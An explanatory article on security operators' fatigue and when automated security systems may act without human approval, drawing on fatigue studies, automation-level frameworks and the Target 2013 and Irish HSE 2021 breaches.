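# When a security system should act on its own because its human operator is too fatigued to respond, and when a human must still decide

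## Security operators, fatigue and how much a machine may decide

Security systems, from antivirus software to car park cameras, raise an alarm when they detect signs of intrusion. A human operator usually decides how to respond, but operators work shifts, get tired, and may face more alarms in a night than anyone could read. Designers must therefore decide in advance which actions the machine may take by itself and which must wait for a human. Engineers have worked on versions of this problem since at least the 1970s, when the machines were remotely controlled undersea vehicles.

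In an invented but ordinary case, one woman is watching a food distributor's computer alarms at 4 a.m. She is nine hours into her third night shift in a row, and her screen holds several hundred alarms, most of them false. A new alarm indicates that a warehouse clerk's laptop is running a tool that collects passwords. If this one is real, the intruder will soon try to move from the laptop to a server. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminals took an average of 29 minutes to make this move in 2025, and 27 seconds in the fastest case it observed. CrowdStrike measures from the intruder's initial access, so some of the 29 minutes may have passed before any alarm sounds.

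The hour is realistic too. Sophos, another security company, reports that attackers launch 88% of ransomware (programs that lock up a victim's files for ransom) outside business hours. The figure covers 661 cases in 70 countries that Sophos handled between November 2024 and October 2025 (Help Net Security, *Ransomware activity peaks outside business hours*, 2026). A working week of 40 to 50 hours leaves 70 to 76% of all hours outside it, so attackers who ignored the clock would still launch most of their attacks then. The remaining difference suggests some preference for quiet hours. Both companies sell protection against this kind of attack, so their numbers are best read as rough.

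### What operators do

In computer security, the operator is an analyst who works in a security operations centre (SOC), a term for both the team and the room. The SOC's software collects alerts from across the organisation's network in one place. The analyst's basic task is triage. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as deciding whether an alert deserves investigation or is a false positive, an alarm set off by something harmless. If the alert looks real, the next step is often containment, which means cutting off a computer, account or address to stop the attack from spreading before anything is repaired.

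Security staff rely on warnings from colleagues as well as software, and few colleagues are awake to give them at 4 a.m. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that, of 444 security staff surveyed for the SANS Institute, a training organisation, 86% respond to alerts from software on individual computers and 77% respond to colleagues who report that something looks wrong.

Physical security operators do similar work. A guard watches several video feeds at once. Security Management's *How to Use AI Responsibly to Prevent SOC Analyst Burnout* gives the example of an alarm-room operator who may get separate notifications from a camera, a noise sensor and a perimeter alarm, and has to work out that they all concern the same intruder. A baggage screener looks at X-ray images and picks out the bags to open. Unlike the analyst, who has to decide while an attack continues, the screener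 can hold a bag until she decides, although the queue grows.

These jobs all require vigilance. Miller (2010), in *Fatigue Effects and Countermeasures in 24/7 Security Operations*, describes it as staying alert for long periods for rare, important events hidden among frequent, similar, unimportant ones, and adds that people do this rather poorly to begin with. People also tend to detect fewer rare signals as a watch goes on, an effect that psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Automation can leave operators with a great deal of responsibility and very little to do until they suddenly have to step in at an unpredictable moment. *Supervisory Control Systems*, a chapter from the National Academies Press, describes this as a growing class of work.

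### Three reasons why nobody answers

An unanswered alarm looks the same in the records whatever the cause. The operator may be too tired to respond, she may have stopped taking alarms seriously, or there may be no operator. Each cause needs a different remedy, and an organisation that picks the wrong one will spend money and still miss alarms.

Fatigue is a loss of working ability that comes from lack of sleep, night work or long hours on one task. Miller distinguishes acute fatigue, which builds up over a normal waking day and clears after one good night's sleep, from cumulative fatigue, which builds up over days of short sleep and takes more than one good night to clear. Miller also describes the effect of the body clock, which adds to both and brings alertness to its lowest point before dawn. The distributor's analyst, on her third night, is probably affected by all three.

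Fatigue typically causes lapses, in which a tired operator answers most alarms at a normal speed but fails to respond to one at all, so her average response time may look acceptable. Miller also stresses that tired people often do not know how badly they are performing, so it is risky to rely on operators to declare themselves unfit. The remedy is rest or relief, through better shift schedules, planned naps or someone to take over. Security Management's *Security Fatigue is a Real Threat* lists the radio among the popular substitutes that do not work. Giving a sleepy operator fewer alarms does not help much either, because people who only monitor automated systems are prone to boredom, particularly on a quiet night shift.

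Alert fatigue is a slower or absent response to alarms because there are too many and most are false. It can affect even someone who slept well. Analysts in this state ignore alerts, disable the rules that produce them or pass them to colleagues, according to *Risk Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models* (2026). This behaviour is understandable given what they see. Uetz and colleagues show one week of alerts from a single detection tool in a real company. Six rules produced 15,060 of them, or about 90 an hour around the clock. The company ran several such tools.

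Better detectors alone will not remove the problem, because attacks are rare. Suppose one event in 10,000 belongs to an attack, and a detector catches 99% of those events while wrongly flagging only 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million events, it flags 99 attack events and 9,999 harmless ones. An analyst who assumed every alarm was false would be right about 99% of the time. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) credits the researcher Axelsson with working out this effect for computer security, and treats it as still a main driver of alert fatigue two decades later.

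The remedy is to reduce false alarms, or at least give operators a better order for reading them. One approach is to score alerts in combination. In an example from Uetz and colleagues, a crashing PDF reader, a newly created user and heavy outgoing traffic may each be too trivial to look at, but together on one machine within a day they suggest an infection. However, a filter strict enough to make the queue short enough to read may also remove some real attacks.

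The survey defines alert fatigue partly by the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision. This share is easy to count, but alerts also go undecided when no operator is present, so it cannot be used to distinguish alert fatigue from absence.

Operator absence is common enough to plan for. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that 79% of SOCs operate around the clock and that the most common size of a full team is two to ten people. A week has 168 hours, so ten people working 40 hours each can keep two seats filled day and night, with little to spare for holidays and illness. A team of five can fill only one seat, and nobody is watching when that person leaves the desk. Some SOCs are not staffed continuously and call people in when something happens.

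Organisations can avoid leaving nights uncovered by hiring outside firms to keep watch, or by running several centres in different time zones so that somebody is always on a day shift. Keeping a person on call at home is cheaper, but it replaces an absent analyst with a tired one. Miller advises waiting 15 to 30 minutes after a nap before doing any safety-sensitive work, because people are groggy when they wake. An analyst woken by phone at 4:05 might be thinking clearly by 4:35, but by then the average intruder in CrowdStrike's figures has reached another machine.

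### How much a machine may decide

If rest, filtering and cover all fall short on a given night, the remaining option is to let the machine do more. The usual way to describe how much more is a ten-level scale from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which studied how an operator and a computer could share control of an underwater vehicle. Later writers have reworded the levels. In the version in *Automation*, a chapter of a 2003 design standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration, the system offers no help at the lowest level. At successively higher levels, it offers a set of options, narrows them down, suggests a single one, acts with the user's approval, acts unless the user vetoes the action within a limited time, and acts and informs the user afterwards. At the highest level, it acts without any human involvement.

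For security work most of the argument concerns three of these steps, and the alarm at the distributor shows how they differ.

Under "ask first", the software proposes cutting the clerk's laptop off from the network and does so only if the analyst approves. If she has fallen asleep, the laptop stays connected and the intruder carries on.

In "act unless stopped" mode, the software announces that it will cut the laptop off in five minutes. The analyst can veto this if she knows, for instance, that the IT department is testing passwords tonight. If she does not respond, the laptop goes offline at 4:05. A five-minute delay is short compared with the average attack, but far too long to stop the fastest ones.

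Under "act, then report", the system takes the laptop offline at 4:00 and sends the analyst a message with a button to reconnect it. Of the three options, only this one could stop a very fast intruder. It also relies on somebody reading the message. If the alarm was false and the analyst is asleep, the clerk arrives at 6:00 to a laptop that cannot print the delivery lists.

In practice, the modes differ in how the system treats an operator's silence. It takes silence as a refusal under "ask first" and as consent under "act unless stopped". A designer who expects tired operators is therefore choosing, in effect, whether the system will err by failing to act or by acting wrongly. Under "act, then report", the operator hears about the action too late to prevent it, and silence only lets an error last longer.

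Engineers also describe these arrangements by the human's role. A human *in the loop* has to approve an action before it happens, as under ask first. A human *on the loop* supervises a machine that can act without her approval, and steps in to stop or reverse it, which covers the other two arrangements. Both phrases describe the system's design whatever state the person is in, so an analyst asleep at her desk is still formally in the loop. The FAA uses a third phrase, *out of the loop*, for a user whose attention has drifted from minute-to-minute operations, and warns that this is especially dangerous when something abnormal needs a quick remedy.

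In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) argue that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. An analyst whose software contains attacks by itself spends the night checking the software's decisions, which is still vigilance work. Their model also separates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which can be automated to a different level. The distributor could let software collect and sort all the evidence about the laptop without asking anyone, but have a person decide whether to disconnect it.

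### Two meanings of needed intervention

When a machine has to act and when a human has to decide are separate questions. A rule that the machine should step in when intervention is definitively needed conflates them.

Machine action is needed when serious harm would occur before any available human could decide. The same attack on the same laptop may call for machine action at 4 a.m. but not at 2 p.m., when six rested analysts are in the room. Because the need depends partly on staffing, an organisation can reduce it by hiring.

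A human must decide when the machine is not allowed to make the decision, even if nobody answers. This requirement may come from a law, a company rule, or a judgement that a mistake would be too serious. It does not depend on speed. The FAA standard keeps the user in command because the user is ultimately responsible for the task and automation can fail. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, it recommends that automation do no more than suggest a preferred option.

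The same event can require both machine action and a human decision. Suppose that by 4:20 the intruder has reached the distributor's servers, and the only sure way to stop him is to shut down the whole network. That would halt every delivery and cut off temperature monitoring in the cold stores. Because the shutdown could do as much damage as the attack, the company has sensibly decided that only a human may order it. But the servers may be lost within minutes, so the machine needs to act. The FAA standard has the same conflict, since it allows automation to override a user who does not have enough time to decide, but its rule on high-risk tasks makes no exception for lack of time.

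A tired analyst may fail to make a decision that requires a human. What the system does then is its fallback. It can escalate, passing the decision to another human who is available, or it can take a smaller step that is easy to undo. At the distributor, the software might ring the duty manager if the analyst has not answered within two minutes, and meanwhile disconnect the one server where the intruder is active, leaving the cold stores alone.

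A fallback has to suit the reason the analyst hasn't responded. Sending the alarm again is useless if the analyst has stopped reading alarms, and a colleague on the same night shift may be just as tired, so it is better to call a centre where it is mid-afternoon. The FAA proposes increasing machine help once a user ignores a critical amount of information, since fatigue may keep people from noticing that they need help. A security system could likewise call a second person after a critical number of unanswered alarms, without needing to diagnose the cause or measure anyone's sleepiness.

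A fallback must also be limited in what it may do. If the software shut down the whole network after the third unanswered call, it would be an act-unless-stopped system with a long timer, and a human decision would never have been required. The company would probably realize this only when a false alarm shut down the network.

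## Experiments on tired operators and on machines that step in for them

A plan to let software take over from tired operators can work only if they miss more attacks than rested ones, the software can tell when they are tired, and its help leaves the organisation better protected. Studies of whether tired people miss more have often used simple laboratory tasks, such as finding a letter T among Ls. A few researchers have tested tired people on a task closer to security work, searching X-ray images of luggage for weapons.

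Researchers score such searches by the hit rate, which is the share of real threats that a person reports, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless items that she reports as threats. Neither means much alone, since someone who stopped every bag would have a perfect hit rate. Researchers therefore also estimate how well she tells threats from harmless items (her accuracy) separately from how ready she is to call anything a threat (her bias).

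### Whether tired people miss more threats

In *Effects of Night Work, Sleep Loss and Time on Task* (Basner, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2008), 24 healthy volunteers, none of them professional screeners, searched simulated X-ray images of bags every two hours over five days. There were 31 sets of 200 bags, and a quarter of the bags contained a gun or a knife. At one point the volunteers stayed awake for 35 hours, working through a night and the following day.

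During the night, the volunteers stopped more harmless bags and their accuracy fell. Their hit rate dropped significantly only the following day, after a whole night without sleep, so missed weapons were associated with the longest time awake rather than with the middle of the night. The food distributor would therefore have more reason to worry about an analyst who stays until noon because their 7 a.m. relief didn't arrive than about the same analyst at 4 a.m.

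The volunteers' hit rate also fell within each session, from 60.2% to 52.2%, with the steepest drop in the first minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Occupational Safety & Sleep*, a set of summaries of fatigue research. Basner and colleagues found that accuracy did not change within a session. The volunteers had become more reluctant to call anything a weapon, which lowers hits and false alarms together and can look like the vigilance decrement.

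An operator who is reluctant to report threats needs a different remedy from one who can no longer tell them from harmless items. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes the same reluctance in screeners who rarely see a threat, and a remedy that many airports use, called threat image projection. The X-ray machines insert pictures of weapons into images of passengers' bags, so that screeners see more threats and learn immediately whether they caught them.

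The type of weapon and its difficulty also affected what the volunteers missed much more than fatigue did. They found 75.3% of the easy guns and 32.5% of the difficult knives, a gap more than five times as large as the fall within a session.

Other laboratory results depend heavily on how much sleep people lose. In *Sleep Deprivation Impairs Object-Selective Attention*, 23 volunteers picked out faces or houses from a series of pictures. They caught 91% of the targets when rested and 75% after sleep deprivation, while false alarms stayed at 4 to 5%. *The Effects of Two Types of Sleep Deprivation on Visual Working Memory* compared one night without sleep with four nights of four hours in bed. The sleepless night made people worse at separating relevant from irrelevant items in a scene. The short nights had no consistent effect, although there were some signs of impairment.

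Most operators get too little sleep rather than none, so studies of sleep restriction are closer to working life than studies of total sleep deprivation. *The effect of sleep restriction on cognitive performance in elite cognitive performers*, a review, covers three studies that gave sleep-restricted people a monotonous task from their own occupation. Trained infantrymen stayed as vigilant as before on a shooting task after six nights with four hours available for sleep each night. Experienced oil-refinery operators ran a simulated distillation process without a significant decline in performance after one night of about 3.5 hours. Only the participants in the third study, who used a flight simulator, got significantly worse. The refinery operators' work is the most similar to watching security alarms, but a modest decline can easily go undetected in studies this small.

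#### Screeners at a working airport

Basner and colleagues said their warning about air safety depended on replicating their results with professional screeners. *Night work, circadian rhythm, and cognitive performance* (Riz à Porta, Michel and colleagues, 2024) is the closest to such a replication, with an analysis of nearly four million decisions by 1,437 screeners at a European airport. The researchers compared night shifts, which began between midnight and 3 a.m., with early shifts from 3 a.m. and standard morning shifts from 6 a.m. The airport's machines showed a test weapon about once in every 50 bags, so the researchers could check whether screeners caught it in 82,251 cases.

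The screeners caught 95% of the test weapons, and the type of shift made no significant difference to that rate. Their false alarm rate was 0.31 percentage points higher on night shifts than on standard mornings, a relative increase of about 2%. On early shifts the relative increase was about 3%. The 2008 laboratory experiment also found an increase in false alarms, but a larger one, which Riz à Porta and colleagues put at 16%.

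Several features of the job may explain why night work did so little harm. The screeners changed position after about 20 minutes at the screen. They had some say in their hours, and national rules gave them 48 hours off after at most three night or early shifts in a row. Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest that repeated night shifts let the body adjust, whereas the laboratory volunteers had a single night. But the researchers did not know how long anyone had slept, and they had to infer the shift times from activity at the machines. Their result supports night shifts as this airport runs them, but it does not show how a screener would perform after 30 hours awake.

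Automatic rejections may also have hidden some lapses. The system rejects a bag if the screener gives no answer within 21 seconds. If these rejections were recorded as the screeners' own, a screener who fell asleep in front of a test weapon would be credited with detecting it.

The evidence conflicts on whether people perform better or worse over consecutive night shifts. *Acute Sleep Deprivation and Circadian Misalignment* reports that people on simulated night shifts searched pictures least accurately on the first night, at least in the harder version of the task. Miller cites pooled workplace data in which injuries and accidents were 6% more frequent on the second night than on the first, 17% more frequent on the third and 36% on the fourth. These findings could both be right, because the body clock may adapt while lost sleep builds up, and an accident is a different kind of failure from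 an error in a picture search. An employer cannot assume from either result that the third night is safe.

There is even less field evidence on long watches. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in Medline, of which only four examined real work and two of those involved radar. In one radar study, performance declined after 30 minutes among operators searching for submarines and after 45 minutes among those searching for aircraft, but the brief report omits the number of people and most of the method. In the other, researchers mixed simulated data into live air traffic and found no decrement among 16 operators. A study of 16 people could miss a moderate decline, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

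### How far these results carry over to a SOC

Computer-security analysts encounter real threats much less often than airport screeners encounter test ones. A screener took about eight seconds per bag, so she saw a test weapon about every seven minutes at the screen. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* cites measurements from one large operation in which about 0.01% of daily alerts belonged to real attacks. At that rate, an analyst who received 90 alerts an hour, as in the company that Uetz and colleagues examined, would see a real one about once every 111 hours, or nearly three working weeks.

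If rarity makes people reluctant to raise an alarm, the airport's 95% is too high to expect in a SOC. Analysts also get less feedback than screeners, who learn immediately when they have missed a test weapon. An analyst who dismisses a real attack may not find out until the damage appears.

In other ways the analyst is better off. She can reopen an alert, look up what the computer did an hour earlier, or ask a colleague. Her work is more like investigating than glancing at a picture, and people often find it easier to stay awake when they have something to work out. Only measurements of analysts could settle how these differences balance out, and good ones are scarce.

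The survey defines the loss of decision quality as Q(0) − Q(t), where Q(t) is the share of alerts that an analyst classifies correctly after t hours of a shift. An analyst who begins at 90% and is at 80% after nine hours has lost 10 percentage points. But for evidence that such losses happen under a stream of false alarms, the survey relies on analysts' own perceptions and on reports from practitioners. Analysts' perceptions are weak evidence because tired people judge their own performance poorly.

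The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, made a more direct measurement in *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025). It tested alert-investigation software from the vendor Dropzone AI. In the study, 148 participants investigated two alerts, one about publicly accessible cloud storage and one about failed logins. Some had the software's help and others worked by hand. Scorers checked each answer against seven steps that a thorough investigation should include.

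Participants working by hand completed 29% less of the investigation on the second alert than on the first, while those with the software completed 16% less. The Cloud Security Alliance attributes these drops to fatigue, but participants investigated only two alerts, and the alerts were of different kinds. The second may have been harder to investigate fully. That alone would not explain why the drop was smaller with the software, unless the software suited the second alert better.

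The gap in correct conclusions is harder to dismiss. On the storage alert, 97% of participants with the software correctly judged whether further action was necessary, compared with 68% of those without it. On the login alert, the figures were 85% and 63%. The product's vendor had an interest in the result, so an independent replication would be valuable. Even if the result holds, it supports giving analysts this help all day rather than only when they are tired, because the software helped on the first alert, before anyone could have tired.

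A task built for the purpose could bring experiments closer to the conditions of a night shift. *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense* describes a laboratory exercise in which people rate the threat level of alerts while watching other screens, and software records hits, misses and false alarms minute by minute. The scoring separates wrong answers from missing ones. This matters when designing a fallback, because a timer can detect that an analyst hasn't answered but not that an analyst has confidently dismissed an alert about a real attack.

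### Whether software can recognise a tired operator

Response time is a poor guide to fatigue, although it is the obvious thing to monitor because a SOC's software already records it. In the faces-and-houses task, volunteers found 91% of targets when rested and 75% when sleep-deprived, but their average response time rose only from 574 to 593 milliseconds, a difference too small to be significant. Riz à Porta and colleagues report that people in the luggage experiment answered faster at night.

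The airport screeners' speed varied with the body clock, as laboratory research predicts. But the hourly differences between shifts were mostly under 0.3 seconds, compared with an average of 8.14 seconds per bag. Session averages varied far more, with a standard deviation of 2.65 seconds. A supervisor therefore could not use the rhythm to identify one tired screener, although researchers can detect it across millions of decisions.

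Lapses of attention are a better sign of fatigue than average reaction time. Narciso, Barela and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Shift Work on the Postural and Psychomotor Performance*, tested 20 technicians who monitor patients in sleep laboratories, before and after a 12-hour night shift. They used the psychomotor vigilance task, in which a person responds to each signal as fast as possible. After the shift, the technicians' mean reaction time was 13% longer, but they had 425% more lapses.

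A short version of this test can predict how well people search luggage. The University of Pennsylvania describes an experiment in which 36 volunteers stayed awake for 34 hours and took the three-minute test every two hours, along with the luggage task. The researchers counted any response slower than 355 milliseconds as a lapse, and used cut-offs of 11 and 20 lapses to sort the sessions into high, medium and low performance. The test correctly passed most people during normal daytime hours and identified impaired people after many hours awake.

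The test is less useful in practice than that suggests. High performers on the test detected threats at a rate only 7% higher than low performers, so a correct "unfit" result predicts only a modest drop in threat detection. The test also takes three minutes, during which someone else has to watch the alarms.

#### Missed test alarms

Test alarms avoid the interruption and measure the work directly, but they are slow. Suppose a rested screener misses 5% of test weapons, as at the airport, and a tired one misses 15%, a figure chosen for illustration. A supervisor who intervenes after three or more misses in 20 tests will catch about 60% of tired screeners and wrongly flag about 8% of rested ones. At the airport's pace of roughly two tests per 20-minute session, 20 tests take more than three hours at the screen.

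The errors matter more when fatigue is uncommon. If one screener in ten is tired, the rule flags about six tired people and seven rested ones among 100 screeners. More than half of the flags are wrong, for the same reason that most intrusion alarms are false. A SOC could insert test alerts more often, but each one lengthens a queue that is already too long, and an analyst who recognises the tests will answer only those.

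#### Bodily signals

A system can collect bodily signals continuously without adding to the operator's work. In *Biofeedback Assistant to Improve Control Room Operators Reliability*, Szabó and Jóvér propose a control-room system that would measure heart rate and the skin's electrical response, and use cameras to follow eye movements and posture. They cite research in which brain waves served adaptive systems better than heart or eye measurements did, but they reject brain-wave recording as too uncomfortable for an eight-hour day. They give no test results, so their system's error rate is unknown.

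Eye closure has had more practical trials, mainly in vehicles. In a control room, an operator looking down to write a note may look much the same on camera as one whose eyelids are drooping. Cameras are much better suited to the simpler task of detecting whether anyone is in the chair. Szabó and Jóvér include that check in their design, and it would allow the system to respond to an operator's absence without assessing fatigue.

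Even a perfect measure of sleepiness might not predict missed threats. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) studied 36 military personnel who searched sonar images of the sea floor over about 24 hours awake. A model used movement data from wristbands to score their alertness out of 100, with scores under 70 indicating impairment by fatigue. The average score fell from above 80 during the day to 69 around midnight and 58 the next morning. Their own sleepiness ratings rose from about 4 to 8 on a nine-point scale. Yet they found 79% of the main targets when rested, 80.5% after midnight and 78.3% the next morning.

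A system triggered by that alertness score would have stepped in soon after midnight, when the average participant was very sleepy and aware of it but was still finding as many targets as before. However, the participants had an automatic aid in the late sessions, which complicates the comparison.

### Whether help triggered by tiredness works

Engineers call a system adaptive if it shifts tasks between human and machine as conditions change. Szabó and Jóvér list four conditions that can trigger a shift: a critical event such as a fault, a fall in the operator's performance below a set level, bodily signs of overload or fatigue, and a pattern of behaviour that suggests the system is malfunctioning. A SOC already uses the first kind whenever its software steps up its response to a severe attack. Using the operator's condition as a trigger is more ambitious. Szabó and Jóvér also group overload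 with fatigue, although the two may call for opposite responses.

Taking work away helps an overloaded analyst but may only bore a sleepy one. Szabó and Jóvér therefore propose that the system give an underoccupied operator a task, such as a scheduled check started early, or suggest a nap or exercise. They cite earlier research showing that feedback based on brain waves affects an operator's workload, but this doesn't establish that it changes how many threats the operator detects. They also quote the judgement that most adaptive systems have remained experimental because machines have difficulty interpreting a user's state.

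An experiment has to give comparable people the same amount of help at random times to show that the trigger itself is useful. Otherwise any improvement might come from the help alone. The experiment also needs a group that has help all the time, because if they do just as well, the sensors are unnecessary. Finally, it needs a group of tired people with no help, to show that there was a loss to prevent.

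Smith and colleagues tested software that was always on. It circled places on the sonar image that might contain a target, and the participant accepted or rejected each suggestion. Like such systems in service, it missed some targets and circled some harmless objects. Each participant completed one session without the software, during the day, and three with it, including both sessions late in the period awake.

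The steady hit rate is encouraging, but it cannot be credited to the software. Rested participants found nearly the same share of targets with the software (79.4%) as without it (78.7%). No one was tested tired without the software, so the hit rate might have stayed steady anyway. The tired sessions also came last, when participants had the most practice. By the final morning they finished the task in 73 minutes, compared with 103 in the rested session with the software, and made fewer false alarms.

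Participants did get worse at judging when they were right. They rated their confidence in each detection from 1 to 5, and Smith and colleagues measured how well these ratings separated correct detections from false alarms, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score fell from 0.75 when they were rested to 0.70 the next morning. Confidence in correct detections stayed about the same, but confidence in false alarms rose from 2.11 to 2.46. Participants also trusted the software less.

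The shift is small and the statistical evidence for it is moderate, but it matters for any system that uses an operator's confidence to decide what happens next. For example, a company might let an analyst order a server shutdown alone if she is sure, and require a second opinion if she is not. By the end of a night without sleep, some of her mistakes would be more likely to go ahead without a second opinion.

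The same experiment offers a rough test of "ask first". Participants accepted about 27% of the software's wrong suggestions when rested and 23% the next morning. They rejected about a fifth of its correct suggestions at both times. Smith and colleagues found no clear effect of fatigue on either error. If analysts behaved similarly, a human approval step would let through about a quarter of the software's mistakes even when the analysts were rested. Analysts may well take more care, since disconnecting a colleague's laptop has more serious consequences than accepting a circle on a sonar image.

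The kind of mistake the software makes also affects how people use it. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment in which people came to rely less on an aid that failed on targets they could easily see, even though it was perfect on the difficult ones. An analyst would have fewer chances to build trust in software that steps in only when she is tired, and she would encounter it at the time of night when she is least able to judge it.

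For the distributor, a fixed timetable would be a cheaper trigger than any sensor. The company knows which analyst is on her third night and when her shift began. It could let the software disconnect laptops without approval between 2 and 6 a.m. and require approval at other times. A timetable ignores differences between people, but it needs no cameras or wristbands and avoids the legal limits on monitoring workers. If the software makes few mistakes and laptops are easy to reconnect, the company may have no reason to require approval at any hour.

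Breaks can also be scheduled in advance. The University of Pennsylvania describes a six-hour simulated night flight in a Boeing 747 in which one group of pilots had five short breaks, an hour apart, and another had a single break in the middle. The frequent breaks reduced sleepiness for at least 15 minutes after each one, and possibly up to 25. That is a short benefit for an analyst with hours left to work, and someone has to cover her screen during each break.

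If a screener does not answer within the airport's 21-second limit, a colleague opens the bag by hand. This works equally well whether the screener is asleep, distracted or undecided, so the rule requires neither a timetable nor a measure of fatigue. A mistake delays a passenger by a few minutes.

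## Target in 2013 and the Irish health service in 2021: attacks detected but not blocked

Unlike at the airport, unanswered alarms led to no further action at the US retailer Target in 2013 or at Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) in 2021. Security software at both organisations detected the intruders before they did the worst of their damage. But both had reportedly set important parts of that software to report attacks rather than block them, and the people who received the alarms did not stop the intruders.

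### Target, November and December 2013

The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) gives the fullest official timeline of the breach. Committee staff compiled it from press reports and outside experts' analyses before Target had finished its own investigation, so some dates may be slightly wrong.

The attackers stole network passwords from Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor that used Target's systems for billing, and entered Target's network with them on 12 November. From 15 November they put malware (malicious software) on a small number of tills, and by 30 November most of the company's tills had it. The malware copied card details as customers paid.

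Target's Symantec antivirus software raised the first known alarm around 28 November, when it detected malicious behaviour on a server. The Senate staff do not say who saw the alarm.

On Saturday 30 November, the attackers installed a second kind of malware on the same server to send the card details out of the network. They installed three versions, and FireEye's detection product raised an urgent alarm each time. *Missed Alarms and 40 Million Stolen Credit Card Numbers* (Riley, Elgin and colleagues, 2014), a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation, reports that a monitoring team in Bangalore got an alert and flagged it to Target's security operations centre in Minneapolis, which did not react.

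The attackers updated this malware twice around midnight between 2 and 3 December. FireEye's product raised more alarms, again without a response.

The attackers began moving card data out of the network on 2 December. Over the next two weeks they collected 11 gigabytes through a server in Russia, moving it between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m. US Central time, presumably to hide it in the traffic of busy shopping hours. Target learned of the breach from the US Department of Justice on 12 December and removed most of the malware three days later. By then the attackers had taken the details of about 40 million credit and debit cards, as well as names, addresses and other personal information of up to 70 million customers.

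Target had spent more than $61 million on its response by 1 February 2014 and faced over 90 lawsuits, according to BGR's *It Turns Out Target Could Have Easily Prevented Its Massive Security Breach*. These were early figures, and lawsuits take years to settle.

#### The case for keeping the last decision

FireEye's product could delete malware automatically. Bloomberg Businessweek, citing two people who audited the product's performance after the breach, reported that Target's security team had turned this option off. MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach* quotes that passage and Edward Kiledjian, who ran information security at the aircraft maker Bombardier Aerospace and used the same product. Kiledjian defended the choice, saying that a security team typically wants to have the "last decision point", but warned that keeping it puts pressure on the team to find and clean infected computers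 quickly.

Like Target, the vast majority of FireEye's customers turned automatic deletion off, according to two experts in a Reuters story quoted in *Target ignored its own warning system* (Dissent, 2014). The experts said customers did this because the feature wrongly flagged harmless data and could halt email and web traffic. A retailer would have had particular reason to fear a halt on the weekend after Thanksgiving.

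The alarms also carried the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate staff say Target's team could have taken them for false positives if the system raised alarms often. At another retailer, Neiman Marcus, staff ignored almost 60,000 alarms during a breach because they thought the alarms were false.

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2014), in *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach*, blames the lack of a procedure that would have ensured a response, and discloses that his own company sells software for this purpose. One of his readers replied that nobody could judge Target's team without knowing how many alarms it handled each day, a number the Senate staff do not give.

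Noise is a weaker explanation for Target's inaction than it would be for ignoring one alarm with a generic name, because two products from different companies had flagged the same server within a few days and staff in Bangalore had already passed on at least one alert. Scoring alerts in combination, as Uetz and colleagues describe, would probably have moved that server up the queue. The noise explanation would be somewhat stronger if Bangalore forwarded hundreds of alerts a day.

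Kiledjian's argument supports having the system ask a human before it acts. At Target, this arrangement left malware on the server for as long as the team in Minneapolis did nothing. A team that keeps the final decision needs enough people to make it and a rule for what happens if they don't.

### The Irish health service, March to May 2021

The HSE runs Ireland's public health services, with 54 acute hospitals and more than 70,000 computers and other devices. In 2021 it had the equivalent of about 15 full-time cybersecurity staff and no security operations centre. The main source on the attack, which used the Conti ransomware, is PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review for the HSE's board.

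On 18 March, an HSE employee opened a malicious Excel file that had arrived by email. On 31 March, antivirus software on that workstation detected Cobalt Strike, which lets an intruder control a computer remotely, and Mimikatz, which collects passwords. Ransomware groups often use both tools. PwC confirms that the software was in monitor mode, so it recorded the malicious commands but did not block them.

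Investigators found no significant activity by the attackers from 1 April to 6 May. On 7 May, the attackers began using administrators' accounts and reached the HSE's servers, where the antivirus software was also set only to monitor. By 12 May they had entered seven hospitals. PwC refers to the hospitals by letter, but the Irish Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) names Beaumont Hospital as the one that warned the HSE.

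| Date in 2021 | Warning | Who saw it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Antivirus software detected two attack tools on the first workstation | Unknown | Nothing on record |
| 7 May | Antivirus software detected Cobalt Strike on six HSE servers | Nobody at the HSE until 12 May | Nothing for five days |
| 10 May | Antivirus software detected Cobalt Strike on two systems at "Hospital C" | Hospital staff | Asked their security supplier, who said the risk was low |
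| 11 May | Antivirus software detected and deleted malware on several systems at Beaumont | Hospital staff | Brought in an incident response firm the next day |
| 12 May | The HSE's security supplier emailed about alerts on two servers | HSE security operations team | Ran the scans that the supplier requested |
| 12 May, late evening | Beaumont told the HSE that suspicious activity was coming from HSE systems | HSE technology office | Decided the next day that Beaumont was attacking the HSE |
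| 13 May | The supplier emailed about unhandled threats on at least 16 systems | HSE security operations team | Asked colleagues to restart servers |
| 13 May | The Department of Health's supplier warned it of a possible attack | Department staff | Called the national cyber security centre and a response firm |

At about 1 a.m. on Friday 14 May, the attackers ran the ransomware at the HSE and six hospitals. The HSE's service desk received the first reports of failing systems at 2:50. Staff found encrypted servers in the data centre at 4:36, and on a call at 5:10 they decided to disconnect the national health network. They then switched off all the HSE's computer systems.

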